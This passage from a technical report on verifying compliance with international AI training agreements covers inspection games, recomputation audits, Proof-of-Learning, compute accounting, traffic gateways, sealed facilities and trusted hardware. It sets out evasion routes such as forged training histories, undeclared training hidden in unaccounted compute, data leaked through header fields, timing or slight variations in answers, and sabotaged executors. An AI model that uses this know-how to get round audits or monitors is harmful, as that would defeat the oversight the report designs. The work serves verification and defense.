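Von Stengel's model quantifies how much a limited audit budget weakens deterrence when the prover sees each inspection and knows how many are left. Suppose the verifier has one inspection for 1,000 segments, and the penalty for cheating is 299 times the gain. The verifier's best plan gives each of the first 999 segments a 1 in 1,299 chance of being inspected and the last segment a 23% chance. The verifier holds the inspection back because using it removes the threat from all later segments.

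With three inspections, a prover planning one violation can still expect a profit of 38% of the gain, even under the best inspection plan. Checking each step independently with a probability of 1 in 300 would reduce that profit to zero with about the same number of checks on average.

The prover decides whether to refuse after learning which segments were drawn. If it can pay a fine instead of opening a false segment, it will do so whenever the fine is smaller than L. The fine then replaces L in the deterrence condition, so it must also exceed 299 times the gain. A right to refuse three challenges without giving reasons would be worse, because a prover with three false segments could refuse to open only those and never be caught.

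*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) proposes TrueBit, a market for outsourced computation that applies a strict version of this rule. A participant that misses a deadline during a dispute loses immediately.

### Testing the verifier before the run

Deterrence depends on what the prover believes the verifier can do. If the prover thinks there is only a 50% chance that the verifier's cluster can rerun a full-sized segment, it will halve every detection probability. To deter cheating, the loss from being caught must then exceed 599 times the gain from cheating, instead of 299 times. Such doubts would be reasonable, since nobody has yet reproduced part of a frontier training run on a cluster a hundredth the size of the original.

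The verifier should therefore recompute a test segment of the largest permitted size before the real run begins. The segment should reach the limits on compute, data and the size of the saved state, and use the same software as the real run. Under the example agreement, the prover could train a trillion-parameter model from random starting weights on public text for 100 steps, which would take its full cluster 2.2 hours. The verifier would then have 27 days to reproduce the final fingerprint on its 116 chips. Because the weights and data are only for testing, neither side has to reveal the contents of a real run.

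A second test could show whether the verifier detects a violation. A third party would change one token in one batch and give the verifier the original batch as the declared data. If the verifier reported a match, the two sides would know the procedure was flawed. Honest test runs would give them a first estimate of how often the equipment causes false alarms.

If the verifier fails, the two sides can lower the hard limits or add chips before the real run depends on the result. They should repeat a shorter test whenever the prover changes its chips or software. Recomputing a single step takes the verifier 6.5 hours and is enough to find out whether a new library gives the same bits, but it doesn't show that the cluster can work for 27 days without an error.

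### Why a verifier might stop checking

The deterrence condition assumes that the verifier will carry out its checks. But each check takes about 75,000 chip-hours in the example, and a verifier that believes the threat is working may prefer to skip them.

Game theorists have studied such conflicts since the 1960s, beginning with arms control and disarmament, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, recount. In a simple inspection game, the prover decides whether to cheat on one segment while the verifier decides whether to inspect it. An inspection costs the verifier c, and an undetected violation does it harm D, which is larger than c. Assume for now that detecting a violation prevents all the harm. The payoffs are:

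| | Prover complies | Prover cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier inspects** | Prover 0, verifier −c | Prover −L, verifier −c |
| **Verifier does not inspect** | Prover 0, verifier 0 | Prover g, verifier −D |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the verifier always inspects, the prover complies, and the verifier could save c by staying at home. If it never inspects, the prover cheats, and the verifier would do better to inspect. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the verifier inspects with probability q and the prover cheats with probability x, then

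(1 − q)g − qL = 0, so q = g/(g + L)

−c = −xD, so x = c/D

The verifier inspects with a probability exactly equal to the threshold in the deterrence condition. The prover's probability of cheating depends only on the resources an inspection uses and the harm it can prevent. If an undetected violation did as much harm as losing 7.5 million chip-hours, the prover would cheat on 1% of segments. Raising the penalty would not change this rate, because the verifier would respond by inspecting less often. Reducing the resources each inspection uses would reduce cheating.

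Von Stengel assumes that a detected violation also harms the inspector, because the inspections failed to deter it. The inspector therefore gains less from detection, so the prover can cheat more often before an inspection becomes worthwhile.

At equilibrium, the verifier's expected loss is c per segment, the same as if it inspected every segment, because undetected cheating cancels out what it saves by inspecting fewer.

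#### Moving first

The verifier does much better if it can publicly commit to a sampling rate q. If q is slightly above g/(g + L), the prover's best response is to comply every time. The verifier's expected cost then falls to qc per segment. When q is 1/300, that is 1/300 of its expected cost in the equilibrium without commitment.

Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership. Von Stengel traces it to work by Michael Maschler and describes an inspector that decides when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another random device with verifiable odds. Inspector leadership also fits the view of Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, that an ideal inspection scheme should bring about legal behaviour.

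Once the prover complies, each inspection uses 75,000 chip-hours and finds nothing. At 3.3 segments per run, the verifier would have 33 clean results after ten runs, and its government might reasonably ask why it still needs the cluster. The results would look the same whether the inspections had deterred cheating or the prover had never wanted to cheat.

*Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on these games, notes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases and raises the question of how that should influence the inspector. Even when compliance is high, cheating begins to pay again if the verifier lets the sampling rate fall below g/(g + L), and the verifier may not find out because it is checking fewer steps.

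#### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version for verifiers that can report only success or failure. If checking costs anything, no payment rule can make it stable for the prover to always train honestly and the verifiers to always check honestly. When every prover is honest, a verifier can report success without checking and receive the same payment.

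Large rewards for catching cheats do not solve the problem. If one prover in 10,000 cheats, the reward has to exceed 10,000 times the cost of a check. In the example, that would be the cost of about 30 full training runs. Any fixed reward will be too small if cheating becomes rare enough.

A state that fears its rival's violations has its own reason to check, unlike a contractor paid only for reports. But the dilemma could return if the state hired a laboratory to recompute the steps, or if several states each left the work to the others. Arun and colleagues list paying those who repeat training and dispute false results as one of the practical problems still unsolved in their own system.

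### Binding the verifier to its schedule

The most direct remedy is to write the sampling rate into the agreement. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set how often inspections occur overall and use a public random device, instead of fixing the number of inspections. Both sides and any outside observer would then know which segments the verifier has to recompute. The agreement should also require the parties to pay for the expected checks in advance, with a reserve for runs where more segments than usual are drawn. Otherwise, a budget cut could end the threat without anyone formally deciding to end it.

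The parties also need evidence that the verifier did the recomputation. If training is bitwise reproducible, an outside body could collect the prover's fingerprints for the steps inside each segment and keep them from the verifier. After a recomputation, it would ask the verifier for the fingerprint at a randomly chosen step. A verifier that skipped the recomputation could not provide it unless the prover helped. A third country could guard against such collusion by occasionally recomputing a step itself.

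### Planting errors for the verifier to find

Teutsch and Reitwießner consider three ways to pay verifiers. Paying for each check encourages people to take part but not to check carefully. Paying only when verifiers find an error encourages careful checking, but only while they expect to find some. TrueBit therefore uses the third way, which is to pay for finding errors and make sure that some occur.

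In TrueBit, the party doing a computation prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. For about one in 1,000 tasks, chosen at random, the rules force it to submit the wrong answer. A verifier that reports this forced error wins a large jackpot. Because verifiers cannot predict which tasks contain forced errors, they have a reason to check every task.

The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that find no error. With one planted error per 1,000 tasks, the jackpot must be at least 1,000 times the cost of a check, so the money available limits how large a task the system can handle securely. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that customers would pay a verification tax of 5 to 50 times the cost of their task.

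Large jackpots also attract fraud, since someone could submit a wrong answer under one name and report it under another. To prevent this, TrueBit requires participants to deposit more than the expected jackpot. It also has to stop those who submit forced errors from warning verifiers, and those who make real errors from claiming the errors were forced.

One planted error per 1,000 checks would be far too few for training audits. A verifier that completes 3.3 checks per run would encounter one about every 300 runs, and the jackpot would have to equal the cost of three full training runs. One planted error per ten checks would be more practical. The verifier would encounter one about every three runs, and a jackpot of ten times the cost of a check would cover the cost of its checks.

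The prover could prepare test segments, each with one altered batch. These must be kept separate from the real run, because all later training would build on any wrong state put into it. At the verifier's facility, one office would check the commitments and pass both real and test segments to another office for recomputation, without telling it which were which. A third party should record the test segments before the draw, so that the prover cannot later pass off a real violation as a test. With the tests included, the verifier could check about a tenth fewer real segments.

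### Incentive-secure Proof-of-Learning

Zhao and colleagues combine planted tests with rewards for honest training. Their blockchain system aims for incentive security, meaning that a prover earns the most by training honestly, even if some cheating goes undetected.

A prover receives a reward R if its work passes, pays up to M for computation and may lose a further penalty γR if the verifier catches it. If it trains a share ρ of the run honestly and passes with probability Q(ρ), its expected profit, leaving out competition from other provers, is

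u(ρ) = Q(ρ)R − (1 − Q(ρ))γR − ρM

The system is secure against dishonest provers if honest training makes a profit and u(ρ) is largest at ρ = 1. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fixed number of checks is enough when the penalty is about the size of the reward, however many segments the run has. Without a penalty, the number of checks needed grows logarithmically with the number of segments.

A few checks are enough because a prover that cheats gains only the computation it avoids. Suppose the reward is twice the cost of training and the verifier checks one of 1,000 segments at random. Skipping one segment saves the prover 0.1% of the training cost but carries a 0.1% chance of losing the whole reward. The expected loss is 0.2% of the training cost, twice the saving, even without an additional penalty.

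#### Flags that do no harm

To make the verifier do its work, Zhao and colleagues add "flags" that do not damage the training run. Every segment has three permitted random seeds: a normal one and two that mark different types of flag. The prover secretly chooses some segments as flags, trains them with the corresponding seeds and commits to the list. All three seeds give valid training, so later segments can build on the result.

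The verifier first recomputes a segment with the normal seed. If the result doesn't match, it recomputes the segment with one of the two flag seeds, chosen at random. It reports that type of flag if the result matches, and otherwise reports the other type without testing it. With only one type of flag, a lazy verifier could report a flag after any mismatch and skip the second recomputation.

The verifier earns a reward for each flag it identifies. If a tenth of the segments are flags, the reward must be at least 21 times the cost of training a segment. At that minimum, the expected payment per check is about 2.1 times the training cost. Checking a segment costs 1.1 times as much as training it on average, because one segment in ten has to be recomputed a second time.

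Flags also make cheating harder to detect. A prover can list a false segment as one type of flag, and the verifier will then miss the fraud half the time. At a sampling rate of one in 300, the chance of detecting one false segment falls to one in 600, and the loss needed to deter it rises from 299 to 599 times the gain. *SEDULity* later adopted similar flags. If a verifier's report disagrees with the prover's list, other verifiers recompute the segment with the listed seed, which would expose the fraud or the mistaken report.

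#### Assumptions that may not hold between states

Zhao and colleagues assume that provers want to maximize their profit and that nearly all of them are honest. Both assumptions are plausible for a market in computing. But a state that breaks an agreement usually wants a forbidden model, and may be willing to spend more on computation to get it. Its gain can far exceed the cost of training a segment, so one or two checks may not deter it.

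They also assume that honest work always passes an honest check, and they impose a very heavy penalty on verifiers that reject it. In the example, the verifier's own hardware would corrupt about 4% of its recomputations. Under such a penalty, approving a suspicious segment would be safer for the verifier than reporting it. An agreement between states should therefore let the verifier report a mismatch without penalty if it hands over its own records for investigation, and punish it only for inventing reports.

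## What a successful recomputation does not prove

Suppose the verifier keeps to its schedule, recomputes three segments of the example run and gets the committed result each time. The prover might want the verifier to accept three claims:

- The prover computed these segments as stated.
- The transcript is the true history of the delivered model.
- The prover trained nothing else.

Recomputation directly supports only the claim about the segments. Even if the verifier recomputed all 1,000 segments and they all matched, it would know only that the transcript leads from the declared starting state to the delivered model. The prover might have reached the same model by another route and constructed the transcript afterwards. The verifier also could not tell from the matches what the prover's other chips were doing.

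### Ruling out a second history

Researchers have produced records that passed early Proof-of-Learning checks without honest training. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed repairs, starting with a stricter definition of success. Under this definition, the verifier should, with high probability, accept a truthful transcript and reject any transcript that declares different data from what the prover used. This has to hold against every forger with a feasible amount of compute, including one who uses more than the original run did.

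To meet this standard, a protocol needs two properties:

- Uniqueness. Even with a lot of time, the prover cannot find a second dataset and settings that would lead to the same final weights through honest training.
- Faithfulness. If the declared checkpoints could not have come from training on the declared data, the verifier can detect it.

Recomputation tests faithfulness. It cannot test uniqueness, because a second history that follows all the rules of training would recompute perfectly.

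Choi and colleagues protect uniqueness with the random seed described earlier, which the prover derives from a hash of the data. The verifier rederives the seed and checks that it generates the declared starting weights and data order. The seed also determines which data the prover holds out from training, so the prover cannot pick a convenient comparison set for later tests.

A forger who changes the dataset gets new random starting weights, and the forgery works only if training from them ends at the old model. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this should almost never happen. Rearranging the neurons in a layer changes the list of weights but not the model's behaviour, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end near any of them. If they lie far apart, a forger would need an impractical number of attempts to reach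 the old model's arrangement. The argument fails for linear models, where every start leads to roughly the same weights. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions guarantee that the arrangements are far enough apart in larger networks.

### Testing what a checkpoint remembers

The seed does not stop a prover from inventing the checkpoints in between, and the verifier can recompute very few segments. The quick screening test mentioned earlier helps here, because it checks whether a checkpoint remembers the data it supposedly just saw. For a text d and weights W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

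M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

where the loss is the model's prediction error. A high value means that the model predicts d better than text it has never seen. The verifier then measures how much memorization rises during segment i:

Δ = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

If the prover trained on d in that segment, Δ should usually be larger than for other texts.

To check the data order, the verifier finds the median Δ for texts from the whole dataset and counts how many of the segment's declared texts exceed it. If the declared order were false, about half would, and the probability of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would be about one in 25,000.

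The verifier can also estimate an upper limit on how much of the declared data the prover skipped. A tenth of the held-out texts have Δ values below the held-out 10th percentile, and about a tenth of any skipped texts should too, because a skipped text should behave like a held-out one. If only 2% of the declared texts fall below that threshold, the prover can have skipped at most about 20% of them. A high limit does not prove that the prover skipped anything, but it is a reason to recompute the segment.

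Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also used three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact data order. On average, GPT-2 remembered each segment's data best at the checkpoint immediately after it. The tests on false transcripts gave mixed results:

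| False transcript | Result |
|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | Memory of earlier segments ended abruptly at the join |
| Invented checkpoints | The checkpoints did not remember their declared data, which was visible from a 1% sample |
| Declared data left out | The test distinguished honest training from omissions as small as 5% in GPT-2, but gave no useful limit for the smallest Pythia model |
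| Undeclared data added | The memory test found nothing, but recomputing the segment exposed the addition |

The memory test misses added data because the verifier doesn't know which texts to test. The effect also weakened towards the end of training in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model but remained clear in the 1-billion-parameter model.

The lowest added compute is 1.3% of training compute, for testing 1% of the data. The verifier measures the loss on a segment's data at both checkpoints, on a random sample of all training data, and on a held-out sample. Each of these four measurements takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or 1.3%, not including the compute for recomputing segments.

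For the example run, 1.3% is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the verifier's 116 chips 120 days. A small verifier would therefore need smaller samples to keep up with training. In the largest Pythia model, the effect was still visible with 0.1% of the data.

### What researchers have tested since

Experiments by Liu and Sharma in 2026 confirmed that the memory test could not reliably detect added data. Their own method caught additions, omissions and substitutions almost every time when the amounts were large enough for effective poisoning.

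Liu and Sharma also prove that their verifier accepts every honest run and set an upper limit on the chance that it accepts a false one. The proof assumes that the hashes and signatures are secure and that the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program.

*OVIG* found that the memory test was too permissive to stop targeted changes to Qwen3-4B. Recomputing segments and comparing gradients did stop them. The memory test therefore looks useful for finding crude fraud and choosing which segments to recompute, but it is a poor substitute for recomputation.

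Some guarantees are mathematical. If the hash function is secure, the prover cannot replace a committed checkpoint, and if the draw is random, the sampling formulas hold. Only experiments support the assumptions that a tolerance catches every harmful deviation, that frontier models remember recent data the way small ones do, and that no forger can find a second training history.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists further tests that could make a second history harder to construct. For example, the checkpoints' performance should improve with compute at the rate researchers have seen in other models, and most gradients should not closely resemble one another. It is unclear which combination of tests would be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that it would take one to three years to develop a way to prove that a transcript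 is the only feasible one.

Limiting the prover's spare compute would also help. If declared work kept all the prover's chips busy, the prover would have little capacity left to search for a second history.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

A verifier could confirm every detail of a transcript and still miss a model that the prover never declared. Choi and colleagues compare their method to inspections of declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty. Detecting undeclared training is more like how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium enrichment, by watching the production process.

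The equivalent for AI is compute accounting. The verifier works out how much all the prover's chips could have done and checks whether declared work explains nearly all of it. Suppose the prover owns 30,000 accelerators, including the 11,600 in the example run. Over 90 days, they provide 64.8 million chip-hours. An illustrative account might look like this:

| Declared use | Million chip-hours | Evidence |
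|---|---|---|
| Example training run | 25.1 | Recomputed segments |
| Answering customers' requests | 27.0 | Repeated requests |
| Smaller experiments | 8.0 | Recomputed samples |
| Repairs and idle time | 2.0 | Power readings and maintenance records |
| Unexplained | 2.7 | None |

The prover has accounted for 96% of the example cluster's time. In the remaining 4%, the cluster could do 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, or about a ninth of the example run.

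The account also relies on the prover's claim that the declared run needed 25.1 million chip-hours, which corresponds to running the chips at 40% of their peak speed. If the prover had secretly reached 50%, the run would have needed only 20.1 million chip-hours, and the unexplained time would rise to 7.7 million.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to estimate how the chips spent their time. The verifier can assume the prover works efficiently and calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should take, as in the 50% case. It can use power meters and other sensors to estimate how many operations the chips performed. Or it can compare the patterns of power use and data movement with those the declared program should produce.

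Each method has a sizeable margin of error. A chip's power use depends partly on the type of operation, how much data the chip moves and its temperature. During the Llama 3 training run, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day. The prover could also declare calculations it never performed, so the verifier needs recomputation to check the declared work as well as sensors to estimate the total amount of computation.

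Training is harder to account for than inference because developers often recompute intermediate results to save memory, which raises the work from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. If sensors showed 8 and the prover declared 6, the verifier could not tell from the total whether the other 2 were repeated calculations or secret training. Over the example run, the difference would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the declared compute.

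Answering requests with a model normally involves no such repeated work, so the verifier can require the measured operations to match the declared ones. An agreement could impose the same rule on training, but this would make the run substantially less efficient.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

The verifier can also check total network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes sending everything that enters or leaves a data centre through gateway devices. A gateway hashes the contents and gives the verifier only the hashes. It also replaces optional details in the packet headers with random values that both sides generate together, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Otherwise, the prover could hide messages in the headers or the timing.

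Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let both sides watch what the devices send. The prover can confirm that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the gateway handles the traffic correctly, so neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover sends the matching data to a protected facility that repeats the work. If the prover has misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of detecting it, however much traffic there was. For a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, the prover might have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

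The design assumes that the data centre mainly answers customers' requests. These requests and their answers pass through the gateway, which leaves a steady record of the computing there. Training leaves a much smaller record. All 24 terabytes of text for the example run could arrive over a single 100-gigabit link in 32 minutes, and the finished weights could leave in under 3 minutes. The run could spend the rest of its 90 days without any outside contact. The verifier would have hashes of the text and the final weights, but no gateway record of the computation that turned the text into the weights.

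The informative traffic in training is inside the cluster, where chips exchange gradients and intermediate results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that a single tap on these links would fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only samples or process the data immediately. The fastest links are also part of proprietary chip packages, which manufacturers would have to redesign to add taps. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less of the traffic. The gateway design leaves internal taps to later work.

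The gateway therefore restricts what can leave the data centre but does not directly prevent secret training. Small variations in a model's answers can still carry hidden data out. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak a 1-terabyte model this way in under three days. Bitwise reproducible inference could largely prevent such leaks. But a secretly trained model might be valuable without leaving, for example if it helped with research inside the data centre and sent out only short results. Finding such a model would still require compute accounting. Nobody has yet tested the complete gateway in practice.

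### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's work into four tasks: confirming that declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres do no large-scale undeclared work, and that no large hidden data centres exist. Recomputation helps with the first. A rational cheater would exploit whichever task the verifier performs worst, so even perfect recomputation would be of little use if the prover could build a hidden data centre.

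The report proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Attackers may break the features, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data that chips exchange | The strongest versions require new hardware |
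| Physical sensors | Meters estimate total computing, while trusted chips check declared work | Estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted communications and hacking | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

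Recomputation belongs mainly to the sensor layer. To find hidden data centres, that layer would also have to track chips from factory to destruction. All six layers are designed to detect projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller violations could go undetected.

If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of exposing a secret run, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, their failures might be related. For instance, a state that could keep its engineers quiet would weaken both the whistleblower programs and the interviews. The three hardware layers also need substantial research into the technical and logistical challenges of chips, taps, sensors and trusted clusters before they are hard to evade.

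The layers that rely on people could start sooner. The technical papers list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, so a similar secret project would need many people to stay silent. That number could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### Honest records of harmful training

Even if the verifier knew about every training run and had a true transcript of each, it would still have to decide whether the runs followed the rules. A prover could declare a dataset that contains forbidden biological sequences and hope that nobody notices. Recomputing the run would confirm that the prover used that dataset, but would not reveal that its contents were forbidden.

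The forbidden material may also be disguised. To detect it, a verifier could compare the data's statistics with those of ordinary text, trace a sample to its original sources, or have an AI model look for suspicious content. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats these as supplementary checks because each has weaknesses. A public source may itself contain hidden material, and text may have unusual statistics only because it is in an unfamiliar language. The verifier also needs a way to inspect the data without learning the prover's secrets.

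A model can be dangerous even if its training used only permitted data and stayed below a compute limit, and recomputation would reproduce its dangerous abilities. General benchmarks may miss such problems. In one *OVIG* experiment, tampering during training changed an image classifier's answers on all ten targeted pictures but lowered its overall accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%. The verifier therefore needs tests for the specific abilities and behaviours that the agreement is meant to prevent.

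## Recomputing a secret training run

To recompute segment 412, the verifier needs two checkpoints, the text the prover trained on between them, and the training code. A rival would like to steal all of these. The checkpoints hold a trillion-parameter model 41% of the way through its training, and the code contains methods the prover may have spent years developing. Few developers would hand any of this over, and their governments would probably forbid it.

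Researchers have proposed several ways around this. The recomputation could take place in a sealed room whose only output is the verdict, or on chips that certify which program they ran. The prover could also supply a mathematical proof that the training was correct, without revealing the data behind it.

### A sealed facility inside the prover's data centre

In a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya places the audit inside the prover's own data centre, so that confidential data never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Cankaya assumes that rival states will never agree on a complex chip that both can trust. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and such a change is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to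 build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

Each side therefore brings a machine that it trusts itself, and a third party brings another. The parts that both sides have to trust contain no computer logic and are simple enough to inspect:

- One-way links carry the verifier's challenges in. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser.
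- Optical splitters give every party the same signal. A basic one is two strands of glass fused together, which either side can examine under a microscope.
- Enclosures and sensors around the room block or detect radio signals, sound and other hidden ways of communicating.

Outgoing messages pass through the prover's relay. The relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything the verifier's machine might have hidden in the beam, and it can send messages in batches so that their timing reveals nothing. A splitter returns a copy of each message to the verifier's machine, which checks that the relay has not altered it.

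Nuclear inspections provide a precedent. A system called CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed.

#### Segment 412 in the facility

Applied to a training segment, Cankaya's procedure could work like this:

1. The verifier sends the number 412 through the one-way link.
2. The prover loads the two checkpoints, the batches, the code and the settings. Splitters give all three parties' machines the same data.
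3. Each party's trusted machine, the instructor, checks the data against the committed root. The instructor is a small device that does little more than hash, compare and manage memory.
4. Each instructor passes the starting checkpoint, the batches and the code to an executor, a fast cluster of ordinary AI chips that nobody has to trust. It withholds the end checkpoint.
5. The executor runs the 100 steps and returns its end state. With 116 chips and a threefold overhead, this takes 27 days.
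6. Each instructor compares that state with the committed one.
7. The instructors compare verdicts. If they agree, the relay sends the result to both sides. For a match, this can be just the fingerprint that the verifier challenged. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Cankaya argues that without the end checkpoint, even an executor that the prover had sabotaged could pass only by computing correctly, because it would have to reproduce 14 terabytes with no copy to work from.

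That argument has two gaps when the work is training. First, each checkpoint ends one segment and begins the next, so an executor that had already recomputed segment 413 would have received the end state of segment 412 as its input. The parties therefore have to wipe the executor between challenges. Second, the prover could hide instructions for reproducing the end state in the executor, instead of the end state itself. If the prover had secretly added a few hundred poisoned examples to segment 412, sabotaged chips could detect that segment, add the same examples and arrive at the committed state. To prevent this, the parties should draw the executor's chips at random from a stock that the prover had no chance to prepare.

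The strength of the comparison between parties depends on how much their machines differ, because a flaw shared by all three could defeat the arrangement. But exact comparison is most practical on identical chips, so the executors would probably all use the same type, and the differences would have to come from the instructors.

#### What the facility leaks and costs

A match reveals almost nothing about the model to the verifier. The verifier's machine could still leak one bit by deliberately reporting a mismatch, since both sides would notice the missing verdict, but the agreed budget for equipment faults would limit this. If the machine could choose which of 24 hours to finish in, its timing could leak another 4.6 bits, unless the relay released every verdict at a fixed time.

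The facility can also run programs that search for forbidden training data, which lets the verifier check rules about content without reading the data. This is riskier, because a verifier that could ask any yes-or-no question could determine a secret setting to one part in a thousand with only ten answers. The instructors should therefore accept only programs that both sides have signed.

Three clusters of 116 chips would amount to 3% of the prover's hardware, above the 1% that Cankaya would prefer. Machines that have held the weights cannot leave the room unless the prover is certain they are blank, so some may have to stay there or be destroyed. Cankaya has not settled how to power the facility safely, and power lines are among the fastest routes for hidden signals. It is also unclear whether every data centre should have its own facility. Each facility adds a place where data could leak,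 but sharing one would mean moving secret data between sites.

### Chips that certify their own software

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a chip. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the chip encrypts the protected data in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read them. The chip also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. This signed report, called an attestation, lets someone check remotely which program is running.

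In a training audit, the prover would run the recomputation in a TEE in its own data centre and send the verifier only the signed verdict. The verifier's machines would have no access to the weights, so the prover would have less to fear. But the verifier would have to trust a chip in the prover's possession.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* describes such a protocol, AFTUNE, for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. Training runs on ordinary GPUs, and a TEE on a server processor later recomputes samples of the run. The TEE in the tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so AFTUNE divides the run into blocks by layer as well as by step. One block might cover 4 neighbouring layers for 8 steps.

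The provider commits to the block's weights and optimizer state at the beginning and end. For every step, it also commits to the values that enter and leave the group of layers in both the forward and backward passes. The TEE needs only these boundary values to recompute the block. One block's output is the next block's input, so the commitments connect neighbouring blocks just as shared checkpoints connect segments. The chain starts from the customer's data and a fingerprint of the original model, which the provider publishes before the job.

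These are the measured costs for jobs of 2,048 training examples, using plain gradient descent:

| Model | Layers × steps per block | Extra training time | Stored data | TEE time per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 × 4 | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146 GB | 48 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
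| Qwen3 14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206 GB | 78 seconds |
| Qwen3 14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |

An Adam-type optimizer raised the overhead for Llama with 4 × 8 blocks from 21% to 33%, because it has more state to save and hash. Running all of the training inside the TEE took 31 times as long as normal training, even for a small image model.

The server processor rounds differently from the GPUs, so AFTUNE accepts results within a tolerance based on relative distance. The rounding error grew with the size of the block. In attacks on the weights, the smallest change that planted a backdoor or flipped a chosen answer was orders of magnitude larger than this error. But these experiments tested only a single change, and the *OVIG* experiments showed that small changes repeated across segments are harder to stop with a distance limit. Checking a finished model's answers in 16-bit arithmetic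 was less secure, because some successful attacks were no larger than the rounding error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* therefore recommends at least 32-bit precision for those checks.

The method would be hard to extend to the example run. At 14 bytes per weight, 16 gigabytes hold about a thousandth of the model. At the 16 trillion operations per second that Cankaya assumes, a server processor would take 26 days to recompute one block, meaning that thousandth of the model over one 100-step segment. The run would have a million of these blocks, and a prover that changed one part of the model in one segment might falsify only a few of them.

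TEEs on AI chips would remove most of this bottleneck. Nvidia's H100 already has a mode that signs attestations and encrypts traffic between the chip and the main processor. A cluster of 116 such chips could recompute a whole segment and certify the result, without separate clusters for the verifier and a third party.

#### Why rival states may distrust the chips

An attestation shows only that some key signed a hash, unless the manufacturer vouches for the key. In an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that an American company had not certified a false key for its own government. With such a key, the prover could sign any verdict it liked. Cankaya doubts that commercial suppliers could be trusted to resist foreign governments, let alone their own.

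The prover also has unlimited time alone with the hardware. *Trusting What You Cannot See* does not analyze attacks on the TEE and acknowledges that a compromised TEE would undermine the protocol's guarantees. Memory encryption leaves some information exposed, such as the pattern in which a program reads its data.

Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem, but sees a commercial reason for progress. Companies such as Apple and Google already use TEEs to convince customers that the companies cannot read their conversations with AI models, so they have an incentive to make attestations easier to check. TEEs are therefore a reasonable choice for a regulator and a company that both trust the chip maker. Between hostile states, they work better as an additional safeguard inside the sealed facility than as a replacement for it.

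### Proving a step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) define a version for training, in which the prover shows that it correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about either. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's chips or put any machine near the prover's data. It does have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof. A mistake in that program could let a false statement pass.

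*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main building blocks. The prover rewrites the computation as a large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and then has to show that these values satisfy the equations. Much of a neural network's computation consists of long sums, and a method called sumcheck can confirm a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover has to give a consistent answer, which a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of doing. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

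#### What proofs cost today

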